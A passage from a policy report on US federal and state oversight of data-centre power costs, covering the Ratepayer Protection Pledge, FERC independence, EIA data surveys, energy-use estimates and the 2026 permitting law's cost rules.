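*7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers*, by lawyers at McDermott, notes that the pledge does not specify the kind of power plant or whether it must be on site. A company could sign a long-term contract with a wind farm in another state, or pay for an existing reactor to produce more.

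The missing date matters most for household bills. If a company opened a 300 MW data centre in 2028 and paid for a new 300 MW gas plant that started in 2031, it could reasonably say that it had kept its promise. But for three years the data centre would rely on existing plants, and in a region such as PJM its demand would help to keep capacity prices high for everyone. Even if the company paid its own bill in full, that would not compensate households whose bills had also risen. *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported that energy market experts doubted from the start that the pledge would protect ordinary customers.

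The first signatories also could not set rates, because utilities and state regulators do that (Stanciuc, *The White House's next AI energy pledge targets the utilities*, 2026). On 23 July Trump therefore announced that 23 governors and 187 utilities and data-centre developers had joined the pledge (Tom's Hardware, *President Trump expands AI data center 'ratepayer protection pledge'*, 2026). SAFE, which campaigns on energy security, welcomed the change because protecting customers "only works" if those who shape rates are committed to it.

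By late November the White House counted more than 300 organisations as signatories on its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* website. It says they deliver about 80% of the electricity that goes to American homes and businesses, but that figure does not show how many of them have changed a rate or financed a new plant.

The governors made a weaker promise than the companies, agreeing to apply the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". All 23 are Republicans, and only four lead states in PJM's region: Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia. Virginia's governor, whose state has the largest concentration of data centres, did not sign. In many states the governor appoints the utility commissioners, but Georgia's voters elect theirs, so Governor Brian Kemp's signature does not commit the commissioners. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed, and eleven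 days after the announcement he ordered a pause on new data centres. This did not break the pledge, which does not set how many data centres a state must accept.

### Whether anyone checks the pledge

The pledge has no reporting requirement or deadline, and no federal agency judges whether companies comply. Trump's proclamation on the day of the signing, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Federal Register, 2026), declared the commitments "the national policy of the United States" but added no inspector or penalty. Lawyers writing in National Law Review say customers cannot sue to enforce the pledge either.

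The White House acknowledges on its website that sceptics asked how anyone could enforce the pledge when state regulators, buyers and sellers determine power prices. It answers that all these groups have now signed. But the signatures it lists for the states come from governors rather than regulators, and a utility that signs still recovers its costs in the way its state commission allows. More signatures make it easier to embarrass a company that breaks its word, but only if someone discovers the breach.

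The pledge could still affect decisions indirectly. The lawyers expect state regulators and consumer groups to cite it as evidence of what the industry considers a fair division of costs. Project opponents might use it against developers that have not signed, and FERC could refer to it when judging whether a connection protects existing customers. DOE made a similar argument in October, citing the pledge in its filing on PJM's auction.

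A signatory can also turn its promise into a contract. If a company agrees to a rate with a minimum monthly payment and the state commission approves it, the utility can collect that payment even if the data centre stands empty. DOE can write similar terms into its loans. Kyle Haustveit, a DOE under secretary, said in Wyoming Public Media's *DOE Under Secretary talks data centers, drought and the “nuclear renaissance”* that the department's loan agreements require utilities to pass the savings from cheaper borrowing on to customers. When asked whether DOE was considering rules that would require data centres to build their own generation, he replied that the companies had come to the table voluntarily.

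Congress took up binding cost rules in the permitting law of December 2026.

### Trump's demand that data centres generate their own power

By autumn 2026, half of the more than 10,000 adults in a Pew Research Center survey said that data centres made household energy costs worse, up from 38% earlier in the year. In October Trump wrote on social media that large new data centres "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and to give or sell any excess to the local community or the grid. He also urged companies to pay residents a "dividend", according to Business Today's *'MAKE DEALS, and get them built'*.

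The demand goes further than the pledge, which lets a company buy its power from a new plant elsewhere, as Google plans to do with the extra output of Constellation's reactors. Such a contract would not be enough if "make their own electricity" means generating it on site. Trump did not say how large a data centre must be for the requirement to apply or how he would enforce it, as Free Press Journal's *'Large Data Centers Should Pay Communities A Dividend'* noted.

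The post by itself creates no legal duty. A president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to order a private company to do something, and no federal law clearly lets him require a data centre to build a power plant. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, because neither the Constitution nor Congress gave him the power.

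Trump could apply the demand where the government is a party to the deal. DOE could require on-site power in a lease or loan agreement, and the Defense Department could do the same on its bases. But most data centres are on private land and need neither a federal lease nor a federal loan. A state could adopt the requirement for its own utilities, and a developer who wants federal goodwill may comply anyway. A company that ignored the post could still connect to the grid on whatever terms its utility and state allowed.

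### How far the president can direct FERC

FERC could do more than these White House offices to change the terms on which data centres get power, so the president's influence over it matters. Congress designed the commission to limit that influence. It has five members with staggered five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president nominates members and chooses the chair, but by law he can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

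On 18 February 2025, four days after creating the energy council, Trump signed an order to bring independent agencies under closer control. FERC and the NRC must now send significant draft rules to the White House budget office before publishing them, and must consult regularly with the president's policy advisers. Their employees need permission to take an official legal position that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's reading of the law.

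The review applies to rules, but FERC does much of its work through orders in individual cases. The White House could have reviewed the national connection rule that Wright wanted if FERC had drafted it, but it had no formal review of FERC's June 2026 orders to the grid operators. The provision on legal positions could have a wider effect. If the attorney general formally concluded that connecting a data centre to the grid counts as transmission, FERC's lawyers would have difficulty arguing otherwise in court, though the judges would not have to agree.

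Trump has also changed the commission's membership. He made Mark Christie chair on his first day back in office, replacing Willie Phillips, a Democrat, who resigned from the commission in April 2025, reportedly at the White House's request. Christie left in August after his term ended. In October 2025 the Senate confirmed Trump's nominees Laura Swett and David LaCerte, which gave Republicans three of the five seats, and Swett became chair. Even so, the new commission unanimously declined in June 2026 to claim the authority that Wright had urged it to take.

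Eleven days later, on 29 June, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the FTC without cause. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent commissions. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, so its members must answer to the president. In a companion case the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve.

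The case concerned the FTC, according to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and lawyers disagree somewhat about how far it settles the matter for FERC. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) treats FERC's commissioners as covered. The dissenting justices also expected the president to be able to remove the heads of FERC and the NRC, according to DLA Piper (2026). Steptoe's *The Supreme Court Kicks Humphrey's to the Curb at End of Term* says questions remain about what the ruling means for FERC. The reasoning seems hard to confine to the FTC, because FERC also makes binding rules and fines companies, and its members had the same three protections. A dismissed FERC commissioner would probably lose a lawsuit to get the job back.

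The threat of dismissal may influence commissioners more than actual dismissals do. When FERC's commissioners rejected Rick Perry's plan to support coal and nuclear plants in 2018, they knew that the president could not lawfully remove them for it. A president could now dismiss a commissioner the day after a vote against a similar plan. Trump had already dismissed a member of the NRC, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, a year before the ruling.

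Firing commissioners, however, is a crude way to get a particular decision. The Senate must confirm any replacement, and FERC needs at least three members to hold a vote. If the president removed three at once, the commission could not approve or reject the grid operators' plans. Under the Federal Power Act, a proposed tariff generally takes effect after 60 days unless FERC acts, so PJM could run its new process without any ruling on whether it was fair. Even a full commission could not justify a decision by citing the president's instructions, because its reasons must hold up in court under the Act.

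FERC's decisions since the ruling are weak evidence of its independence. In September 2026 it suspended the PJM auction that the White House had wanted held that month, but DOE later sided with the commission on the cost rules. FERC has not yet publicly faced a case in which the president wanted one result and the statute supported another.

Presidential control of the commissioners may appeal to people who want one person to be accountable. Voters who dislike a federal decision on transmission could blame the president, who could no longer say that he did not control the commissioners. Opponents answer that investors in power lines and plants need rules that last longer than one administration. A company may take 40 years to recover the cost of a line, and it has less reason to build if each new president can replace the commissioners who approved its rates.

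## Chips, computing clusters and load data: what agencies control and count

Even a president who could direct every FERC commissioner would not have a reliable count of how much electricity data centres use or know which planned sites companies will build. Two departments hold most of the relevant federal information. The Commerce Department controls chip exports and in 2024 proposed to track the largest computing clusters. DOE runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its statistical agency, EIA, collects data on the country's electricity.

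### Licences for chips that leave the country

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad. It has required licences for sales of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending the licence requirement to most of the world. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In January 2026 the bureau loosened its policy on China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the performance of Nvidia's H200.

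Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter had to certify that enough of the same chips remained for American customers, and its shipments to China could not exceed half of what it sold in the United States. The bureau therefore had to consider the domestic chip supply, but not whether there was electricity to run the chips.

A chip sold to a data centre in Ohio needs no export licence, so the bureau has no comparable record of it. This gap makes electricity forecasts less certain. The Berkeley Lab estimates by Smith and colleagues start from chip shipments, and the researchers had to assume that every custom AI chip ordered by companies such as Google and Amazon is installed in the United States. Google sells computing time on its own chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but the researchers found no data on how many chips are abroad.

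### The 2024 proposal to report large clusters

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a reporting rule so that the government would know who was assembling the largest computing clusters. A cluster is a group of chips joined by very fast networks to work on one task, such as training an AI model. The rule would have required quarterly reports from any company that had, or planned to acquire within six months, a cluster capable of more than 10^20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) operations a second. Companies would also have had to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations in total.

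The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. Biden's 2023 order on AI had told Commerce to use the law this way and to ask for each cluster's location and total computing power.

The order did not cover electricity use, but an engineer could have estimated it from the reported data. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of that period, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A cluster at the threshold would therefore have had about 100,000 of them. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the site would have needed roughly 140 MW. Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt, and a cluster of Nvidia's next generation would have reached the threshold at around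 80 MW.

Many sites on such a list would have been ones that worry utilities, since both figures exceed the 50 MW threshold FERC suggested for a large load. But six months' notice would have been little use to a utility that needs several years to build a line. The reports would also have gone to national security officials, who had no duty to pass them to grid planners.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, before Commerce had finished the rule.

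### Commerce's standards centre and its data-centre inquiry

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests AI models for security risks, such as whether they could help with cyberattacks, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no role in where companies run the models or how much power the models need.

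On 4 September 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, asked the public how federal policy could support the growth of data centres, according to Data Center Frontier's *USG Report*. It consulted DOE on the questions, which covered energy demand, land, workers, trusted equipment and data security. NTIA planned to publish a report with recommendations based on the answers. Comments were due by 4 November, the day before the presidential election, so any recommendations would have gone mainly to the next administration.

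Official expectations quickly went out of date. In the announcement, NTIA cited a projection that US demand for data centres would grow by 9% a year through 2030. Smith and colleagues now expect data centres' need for grid connections to grow by 22% a year between 2024 and 2030.

### DOE as an owner of computers

DOE is both an energy agency and a major user of compute. It runs two of the world's most powerful supercomputers, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, according to *AI, Energy, and Climate* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group. The department knows what chips these machines contain, what work they do and how much electricity they use, information it lacks about private data centres. Frontier drew about 25 MW and Aurora about 39 MW in the tests that rank the world's fastest computers.

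The next machines will be larger. In October 2025 DOE announced a system called Solstice for Argonne, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With cooling, it might need around 200 MW. Argonne is in PJM's region, so DOE would be a large customer there and face the same capacity shortage as private companies.

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, under which he ordered DOE to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a single research platform. The Energy Secretary is responsible for carrying it out, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The order's priorities include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors.

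In December 2025, 24 organisations, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, signed agreements to take part. In February 2026, DOE published a list of 26 scientific challenges, including speeding up decisions about the grid. In March, it offered $293 million to research teams. The order gave DOE until 21 August 2026 to demonstrate an early version of the platform on at least one challenge.

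The Genesis Mission has a clearer line of responsibility than any federal effort to power private data centres, because it has one lead department, deadlines and a federal owner for many of the machines. But it is for scientific research, and it gives DOE no duty to supply commercial AI companies with electricity. Its agreements with chipmakers and AI companies could help DOE learn what they plan to build, although the companies agreed to cooperate on research, not to disclose their expansion plans.

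### What EIA counts

EIA (2025) runs ten surveys of the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity. The surveys show how much power each plant generates and how much each utility sells, but they divide a utility's customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, with no separate category for data centres. *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) reports that EIA attributes the growth in electricity use it forecasts for 2026 and 2027 to data centres and manufacturing. EIA's regular surveys cannot show how much of that growth comes from data centres.

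The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes two earlier attempts by EIA to fill the gap. In a pilot study published in 2021, EIA surveyed 50 facilities and received nine usable responses. In early 2024 it tried to survey cryptocurrency mines, which are data centres that earn digital currency by performing calculations, with penalties of up to $12,937 per violation. It used an emergency procedure to begin that survey without the usual public comment.

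A trade association and a Bitcoin company sued in Texas, and within a day a federal judge temporarily stopped the survey. The judge noted the companies' claims that they would face penalties, compliance costs and disclosure of proprietary information. EIA soon agreed to end the survey and destroy the data it had collected. EIA had the legal power to demand the data, but it gave the companies grounds to sue by skipping a step.

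In March 2026 EIA started again with voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington State, and the northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It identified 196 companies with data centres there and asked each to report on at least one centre's electricity consumption, servers, cooling and on-site generation (EIA, 2026). EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senator Elizabeth Warren that a second round would cover at least three more states and that both rounds should finish by 30 September. He called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey (EIA, 2026).

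EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. Form EIA-872 would cover every data centre with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, a threshold far below those of FERC and NERC. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, taking 12,200 hours and costing about $1.16 million in total. At less than nine hours per form, the burden would be trivial for a company building a 300 MW site. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a campus of several buildings that share power and cooling would also have to report, and the 2026 permitting law requires EIA to count computing sites on an existing form for utilities.

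The public can comment until 26 January 2027. EIA must then send the form to the White House budget office and allow another 30 days of comment, after which the office has up to 30 days to decide. Even without delays, approval could take until late March. EIA did not state in the notice whether answering would be compulsory. If it is voluntary, the response could be as poor as in the 2021 pilot, in which four out of five facilities gave no usable answer.

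The first forms would cover the electricity data centres used in 2026. The survey would give forecasters a better starting point, though EIA's notice describes no questions about sites that companies have planned but not yet built.

### How far apart the estimates are

Until EIA has measurements, everyone relies on estimates, and the table compares recent ones for current use. The Harvard-led study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. Its results are cited here from Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* and The Vanguard USA's *Study*. The Virginia shares come from Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*.

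| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | All US data centres except cryptocurrency mines, 2024 | Installed servers and chips, multiplied by average power draw, plus cooling and other equipment | 192 TWh |
| Harvard-led study | 403 large sites, May 2024 to April 2025 | Each site's capacity, multiplied by the hours in a year and an assumed level of use | 82 TWh (range 68 to 99) |
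| Harvard-led study, Virginia only | 142 of those sites | Same | 21.4 TWh, about 15% of the state's electricity sales |
| Dominion | Its own Virginia customers, 2025 | Utility's estimate of its sales | 28% of its sales |

The researchers on the Harvard-led study started with a commercial list of 675 sites and kept the 403 they could confirm with satellite images and maps. Those sites have an average capacity of 39.9 MW. Running at full capacity all year, they would use about 141 TWh, so the central figure corresponds to about 58% of capacity. The researchers had to assume this level of use because companies do not publish it. A different assumption accounts for most of the gap between 68 and 99 TWh.

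The national figures differ by more than 100 TWh mainly because they count different things. Smith and colleagues include servers in small data centres and company offices, while the Harvard-led team counted only large sites it could verify and left out power generated on site. The two Virginia percentages also have different denominators, because Dominion reports data centres' share of its own sales, not the whole state's. Its territory includes the dense cluster in northern Virginia.

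Forecasts vary even more. In early 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that US data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030, some 220 TWh less than Smith and colleagues' central forecast a year later. The gap is larger than the centres' total use in 2024. Both forecasts used broadly the same method, so most of the difference comes from newer assumptions about how many servers and chips companies will install.

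Estimates that agree may not be independent evidence, because researchers often reuse one another's figures. According to a review cited by the Congressional Research Service, weak data in one estimate can undermine later work that relies on it.

### One data centre, three requests

When a company applies to several utilities for the same data centre, each may include it in its forecast. FAS points out that local projections can then count the project twice. Measuring current use would not prevent this.

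Suppose a company wants to build one 300 MW data centre in the mid-Atlantic and applies to utilities in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, intending to accept the best offer. Each utility receives a plausible request and doesn't know about the other two. PJM relies on the utilities' forecasts, so if all three include the full amount, it will plan for 900 MW even though at most one of the sites will open.

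Utilities discount these requests because they know that developers abandon many projects. If each of the three utilities assumes that the project has an even chance of going ahead, their forecasts add up to 450 MW, which is 50% more than the 300 MW the company wants. The total would be right if each utility counted only 100 MW, but to choose that figure, a utility would need to know that two competitors had received the same application. If it guesses that five did, the region will plan for too little power.

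The mistake is expensive when many companies do the same. With ten such companies, the utilities' discounted forecasts would total 4,500 MW for 3,000 MW of real demand. Buying capacity for the extra 1,500 MW would cost about $178 million a year at the price in PJM's July 2026 auction, before the reserve margin. Households would pay part of this.

Study deposits discourage some duplicate requests, but $250,000 is small compared with the several billion dollars a 300 MW data centre costs. PJM's new registry of large loads could help identify a company that files several requests within PJM. It might miss a request filed under a subsidiary's name, and it would not show one filed in a part of Indiana served by another grid operator.

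### A proposal for common metrics

FAS's *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* proposes a larger federal system for measuring AI's energy use. DOE and NIST would jointly lead the work, and the White House science office would coordinate it. EPA would collect environmental data, and FERC would use the results to improve its guidance on reliability.

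NIST would first define standard measures with industry and researchers, and publish them within 12 months for companies to adopt voluntarily. The measures would cover how efficiently a building uses power, how much computing the chips do per watt, how much water and energy cooling takes, how much carbon each AI task produces, and the equipment's impact from manufacture to disposal. The most common existing measure, power usage effectiveness, is a building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A data centre that draws 300 MW and delivers 250 MW to its servers has a value of 1.2. The ratio does not reflect whether those servers are doing useful work or running half idle.

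Under the FAS proposal, Congress would make reporting compulsory after a six-month voluntary trial. FAS suggests a reporting threshold such as 10 MW of computing equipment, and a separate one for developers that train very large models. Companies would report on a new form, tentatively called "Form EIA-AI-01", and EIA would feed the results into its energy outlook and FERC's reliability work.

Common definitions would help because current figures are hard to compare. Estimates of the electricity needed for one request to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, according to *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A service that answers a billion requests a day would draw an average of 10 MW at the low estimate and 125 MW at the high one. ARI also wants Congress to require reporting to EIA, with separate figures for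 training models and for answering requests.

Companies object that such data would reveal trade secrets. A rival that knew how much power a site used, and for what kind of work, could estimate how many chips it had and how fast the business was growing. FAS suggests that NTIA meet with industry to settle these concerns and that smaller companies could report through their cloud providers.

The Harvard-led team used a commercial list and satellite images to find hundreds of sites, so their locations are hardly secret. Owners have a stronger case for keeping their level of use and mix of work confidential. EIA can already protect such data under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, which its November proposal relies on. The agency would publish only totals, and officials who disclosed an individual company's answers could go to prison.

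Totals can still reveal a company's electricity use where there are few sites. The Harvard-led team found only two in Wyoming. If different companies own them and EIA published a total for the state, each could subtract its own use to learn the other's. EIA would have to withhold the total or combine Wyoming with neighbouring states, and a combined total would be less useful to Wyoming's utilities.

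The same law creates a harder problem, because agencies may use information collected under it only for statistics. EIA could not give PJM a list of companies to check for duplicate requests, or tell the White House that a particular signatory had broken the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Yet in a March 2026 letter published by Warren's office, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley gave compliance with the pledge as one reason for a mandatory survey. Congress could allow regulators to see individual answers, but companies would then have more reason to resist the survey or understate their energy use. The proposed Clean Cloud Act would go further and use the reported data to set fees.

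FAS's proposal covers more data than grid planners need, such as how much carbon an individual AI task produces. Planners mainly want to know where a site will be, how much power it will draw, when it will open and whether it can reduce its use in a shortage. A short confidential form on these points would be easier to defend than one covering the equipment's whole life. The proposal would also divide the work among DOE, three Commerce agencies, EPA, FERC and the White House, so authority over data collection might end up divided, as authority over electricity already is.

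### Whether any office connects chips to power

Berkeley Lab comes closest to joining the two kinds of forecast, because it buys shipment forecasts from market research firms and converts them into estimates of electricity use. Congress ordered its original study in the Energy Act of 2020, and DOE paid for the 2026 update. BloombergNEF also uses a chip-based model, but as a private company it has no public duty to publish its forecasts.

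A chip-based forecast avoids the double counting that can occur in a list of connection requests, because a company that asks three utilities for the same 300 MW will buy only one set of chips. If utilities' forecasts for 2030 added up to much more than the 148 GW of grid connections that Smith and colleagues derive from chip shipments, federal officials would have reason to suspect duplicate or speculative projects.

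This method is limited because manufacturers' orders give reliable information for only six months to two years, less time than it takes to build most power plants and lines. In their latest data, Smith and colleagues found that forecasts of 2030 chip shipments had fallen by as much as half, partly because companies are buying fewer but more powerful chips. They also did not model what happens if the chips have no electricity. A shortage in Virginia might delay purchases or send the equipment to Texas or abroad, but their national total would not change.

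The study also does not forecast peak demand for each utility, the figure grid planners need most. To do so, an office would need chip orders from manufacturers, site plans from developers and applications from utilities. In July 2024, a working group of outside advisers to the Energy Secretary issued a report after questioning all three kinds of company, including Nvidia, Microsoft and several grid operators. The report's subjects included better projections of power needs, according to Data Center Frontier, but the group could only make recommendations.

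DOE would be a natural place for a permanent version, since it already funds the Berkeley researchers and includes EIA. Congress made EIA's data and forecasts independent of the department's political leaders, so the Secretary could not simply take them over. Commerce would have to contribute whatever it learns about chip supply, and neither department could make utilities share developers' applications without new authority or a carefully prepared survey. Even with all this information, a chip forecast might show that two of a company's three applications were surplus, but not which one the company meant to keep.

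## The 2026 permitting law: what Congress assigned to whom

No president or agency can take away authority that a statute has given to someone else, but Congress can. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a 500-page law on federal permits, power lines and the cost of serving data centres. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) describes the Energy Policy Act of 2005 as the last law before BAAJA to make major changes to federal permitting. Congress gave FERC most of the new work on electricity and left retail rates and data centre siting to the states.

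### From a cost bill to a 500-page law

The House acted first on data-centre costs when its Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52–0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act in July 2026, according to Roundtable Weekly, a property industry newsletter. The bill would have required state regulators to consider standards under which data centres paid the added cost of the infrastructure that serves them, but states could have rejected those standards. The committee also narrowed the bill, and Representative Paul Tonko, a Democrat, complained that members were "not doing what this moment demands of us", according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

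In September the House passed a bill with this aim, apparently the same bill. CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* linked the vote to growing pressure on lawmakers to respond to the data-centre boom. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, then blocked it in the Senate because he thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

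On 30 September Heinrich introduced a much broader bill with Senators Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, both Republicans. The four led their parties on the Senate's environment and energy committees. Their bill combined charges for data centres with faster permits for pipelines, power plants and power lines. The Senate later put the text into H.R. 2347, an unrelated tax bill that the House had passed in April, as Libnanews' *US* explains.

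Oregon's senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, delayed the vote because they wanted amendments, including one to ban data centres on public land (Groetzinger 2026, *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*). The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on 19 November. Fifteen members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, including its leader, Chuck Schumer. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, voted against it (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House approved the Senate's text 249–176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour.

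The House accepted the Senate's version, so descriptions of that version also describe the law. Descriptions of the September draft are less reliable as guides to the law. The draft gave FERC 270 days to revise its pricing policy and another 270 to propose a rule, while the law allows 90 days for both.

### What FERC must do about transmission prices

Section 2107 of the law, on protecting ratepayers, has a federal part and a retail part. In the federal part, Congress directs FERC to replace a 1994 pricing policy. Under that policy, a utility that expanded its network for a new customer could generally charge the higher of the embedded cost and the incremental cost, but not both. The embedded cost is the customer's share of the existing network, and the incremental cost is the cost of equipment the utility would not have needed without that customer.

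FERC must now set a policy under which transmission rates for computing sites reflect both costs. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) calls this a major shift in transmission pricing. The policy applies to customers, usually utilities, that buy transmission service on behalf of data-centre owners or operators. FERC took the same approach in its June orders to the grid operators, and can do so here without deciding whether a data centre's own connection is a federal or state matter.

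A utility must credit the extra payments against its annual revenue requirement, the total that FERC allows it to collect for its transmission system. Without the credit, the utility could recover the cost of a new substation twice, once from the data centre and once from its other customers.

FERC must also offer a lower rate for non-firm service, which the grid operator can interrupt. The law does not set the discount or the conditions for an interruption, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*. FERC may put computing sites in a separate customer class and divide some costs among the class instead of tracing each one to a single site. This half of section 2107 sets no minimum site size, so FERC has to decide which sites qualify.

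The 90 days run out on 3 March 2027. FERC must then issue a final rule within a year of its proposal's publication, by about March 2028. Wright's 2025 deadline had little force, but Congress wrote this one into law, so a court could order FERC to act if it missed the date. Because this is a rule and not an order in a single case, the White House budget office can probably review the draft under Trump's 2025 executive order on independent agencies.

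FERC must meet the deadline while also ruling on the six grid operators' plans for large loads and on NERC's standards for computing sites. PJM has asked for a decision on its connection plan by mid-March. McCarthy (2026) reports in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the main question is how the commission will prioritise the new work.

### The limit on what other customers pay

The retail half of section 2107 prohibits utilities from passing the added retail cost of serving a data centre to other customers, including the cost of power plants, storage, transmission and local distribution. According to PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law* (2026), a regulator has to ask how much the utility would have saved by never agreeing to serve the site.

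This protection applies to data centres that need 20 MW or more, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The draft counted sites under one owner together and phased projects at their full planned size, so a company could not avoid the rule by starting with a 15 MW building. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the draft, calls the rule a floor because a state may charge a data centre more than its added cost but not less.

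Before a utility builds anything for a new data centre, it must obtain financial guarantees or a contribution towards the cost. The data centre company still owes the unpaid part if it ends its contract or stops buying power early. The duty falls on utilities, and the state commissions that approve retail rates will usually be the first to judge whether a utility has met it. AP simplified this arrangement when it wrote that federal regulators would require data centres to have plans to pay for their demand or build their own power.

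Whitehouse said that the bill would make "current and future data centers" pay for upgrades, but the retail provisions are narrower. Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Senate text, says the guarantees apply to newly connecting data centres and that the bill generally preserves arrangements regulators have already approved. Existing data centres may still pay more through FERC's transmission rates, depending on the rule FERC writes.

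### A 300 MW data centre before and after the law

Suppose a Midwestern utility owns its power plants and buys transmission at rates that FERC approves. Its customers' combined demand peaks at 5,700 MW. Each year they pay $570 million for transmission and $1,140 million for the plants, not counting fuel.

A company then asks for 300 MW. The utility spends $400 million on new lines and a substation, and $900 million on a gas plant. If each dollar of equipment costs customers ten cents a year in interest, profit, depreciation and upkeep, the lines and substation add $40 million a year to customers' bills and the plant adds $90 million.

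In the "before" column of the table, the state and FERC divide every cost according to peak demand, a common method. The data centre accounts for 5% of the new 6,000 MW peak, so it pays 5% of each cost. In the "after" column, the data centre pays for the new equipment and a 5% share of the existing transmission network.

| Annual payment ($ million) | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
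| Data centre, transmission | 30.5 | 68.5 |
| Data centre, power plants | 61.5 | 90.0 |
| Data centre, total | 92.0 | 158.5 |
| Other customers, transmission | 579.5 | 541.5 |
| Other customers, power plants | 1,168.5 | 1,140.0 |
| Other customers, total | 1,748.0 | 1,681.5 |

Other customers paid $1,710 million for transmission and plants before the company arrived. Under the old method, their bills rise by $38 million, or 2.2%. Under the law, they fall by $28.5 million, or 1.7%, because the data centre helps pay for a network that the others had been paying for alone. Other customers pay the same for power plants as before. The state could lower their bills further by also charging the data centre for some of the existing plants.

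The credit accounts for much of this result. After the expansion, the utility's transmission system costs $610 million a year. The utility subtracts the $40 million that the data centre pays for the new equipment and divides the remaining $570 million among all customers, including the data centre. If it divided the full $610 million, it would collect $40 million more than it spends.

Some states had already created special rates for large customers, so the old arrangement was not always as generous to data centres as in this example. Under the new one, a data centre's bill depends on how much of the spending regulators attribute to it. The utility might argue that it would soon have needed half of the new lines anyway. If that were allowed under FERC's method, the data centre would pay $49.5 million for transmission instead of $68.5 million, and other customers would pay $19 million a year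 more than in the table. PJ Media expects the arguments to centre on these assessments.

The exit rule involves larger sums. If the utility recovers the equipment's $1.3 billion cost evenly over 40 years and the company leaves after ten, $975 million remains unpaid. Before the rule, other customers could have ended up paying it if the contract had no exit fee. Now the company owes it, and the utility should have guarantees to draw on. The company might owe less, because a region short of power would probably have other uses for the gas plant.

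The protection may work less well in PJM's region, where data centres also raise the capacity price that everyone pays. For a utility of this size in PJM, each $10 per MW-day increase in that price would cost the other customers about $21 million a year. State commissions will have to decide whether the added cost of serving a data centre includes its effect on the capacity price, which is hard to measure for any one site. John Walke, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, disputed Whitehouse's claims for the bill and objected that it "doesn't protect people from any other data center-driven costs", according to Common Dreams' *Will House Democrats Fight BAAJA*.

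Estimates of the total effect vary widely. Goggin and colleagues, supported by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, calculated that the draft's federal pricing rules could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centres, $35 billion more than under current policy. Heinrich's office said the figures covered the next decade. King and colleagues, at the research firm Rhodium Group, projected that the draft's main provisions would lower household electricity bills by $50 to $78 a year in 2040. Trump said at the signing that the law would save a typical household at least $400 a year on its delivery bill, more than five times Rhodium's highest estimate.

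### A possible exemption

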